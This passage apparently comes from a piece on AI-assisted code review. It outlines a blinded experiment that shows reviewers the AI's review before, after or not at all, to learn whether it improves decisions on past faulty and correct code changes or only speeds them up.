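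A team can test these options on its own code. It could collect past changes that later proved wrong, mix them with correct ones, and have people who don't know the outcomes review them. Some reviewers would see the AI review first, some would see it after recording their own verdict, and some wouldn't see it. Comparing false approvals and false alarms across the groups would show whether the AI review improves people's decisions or only speeds them up.
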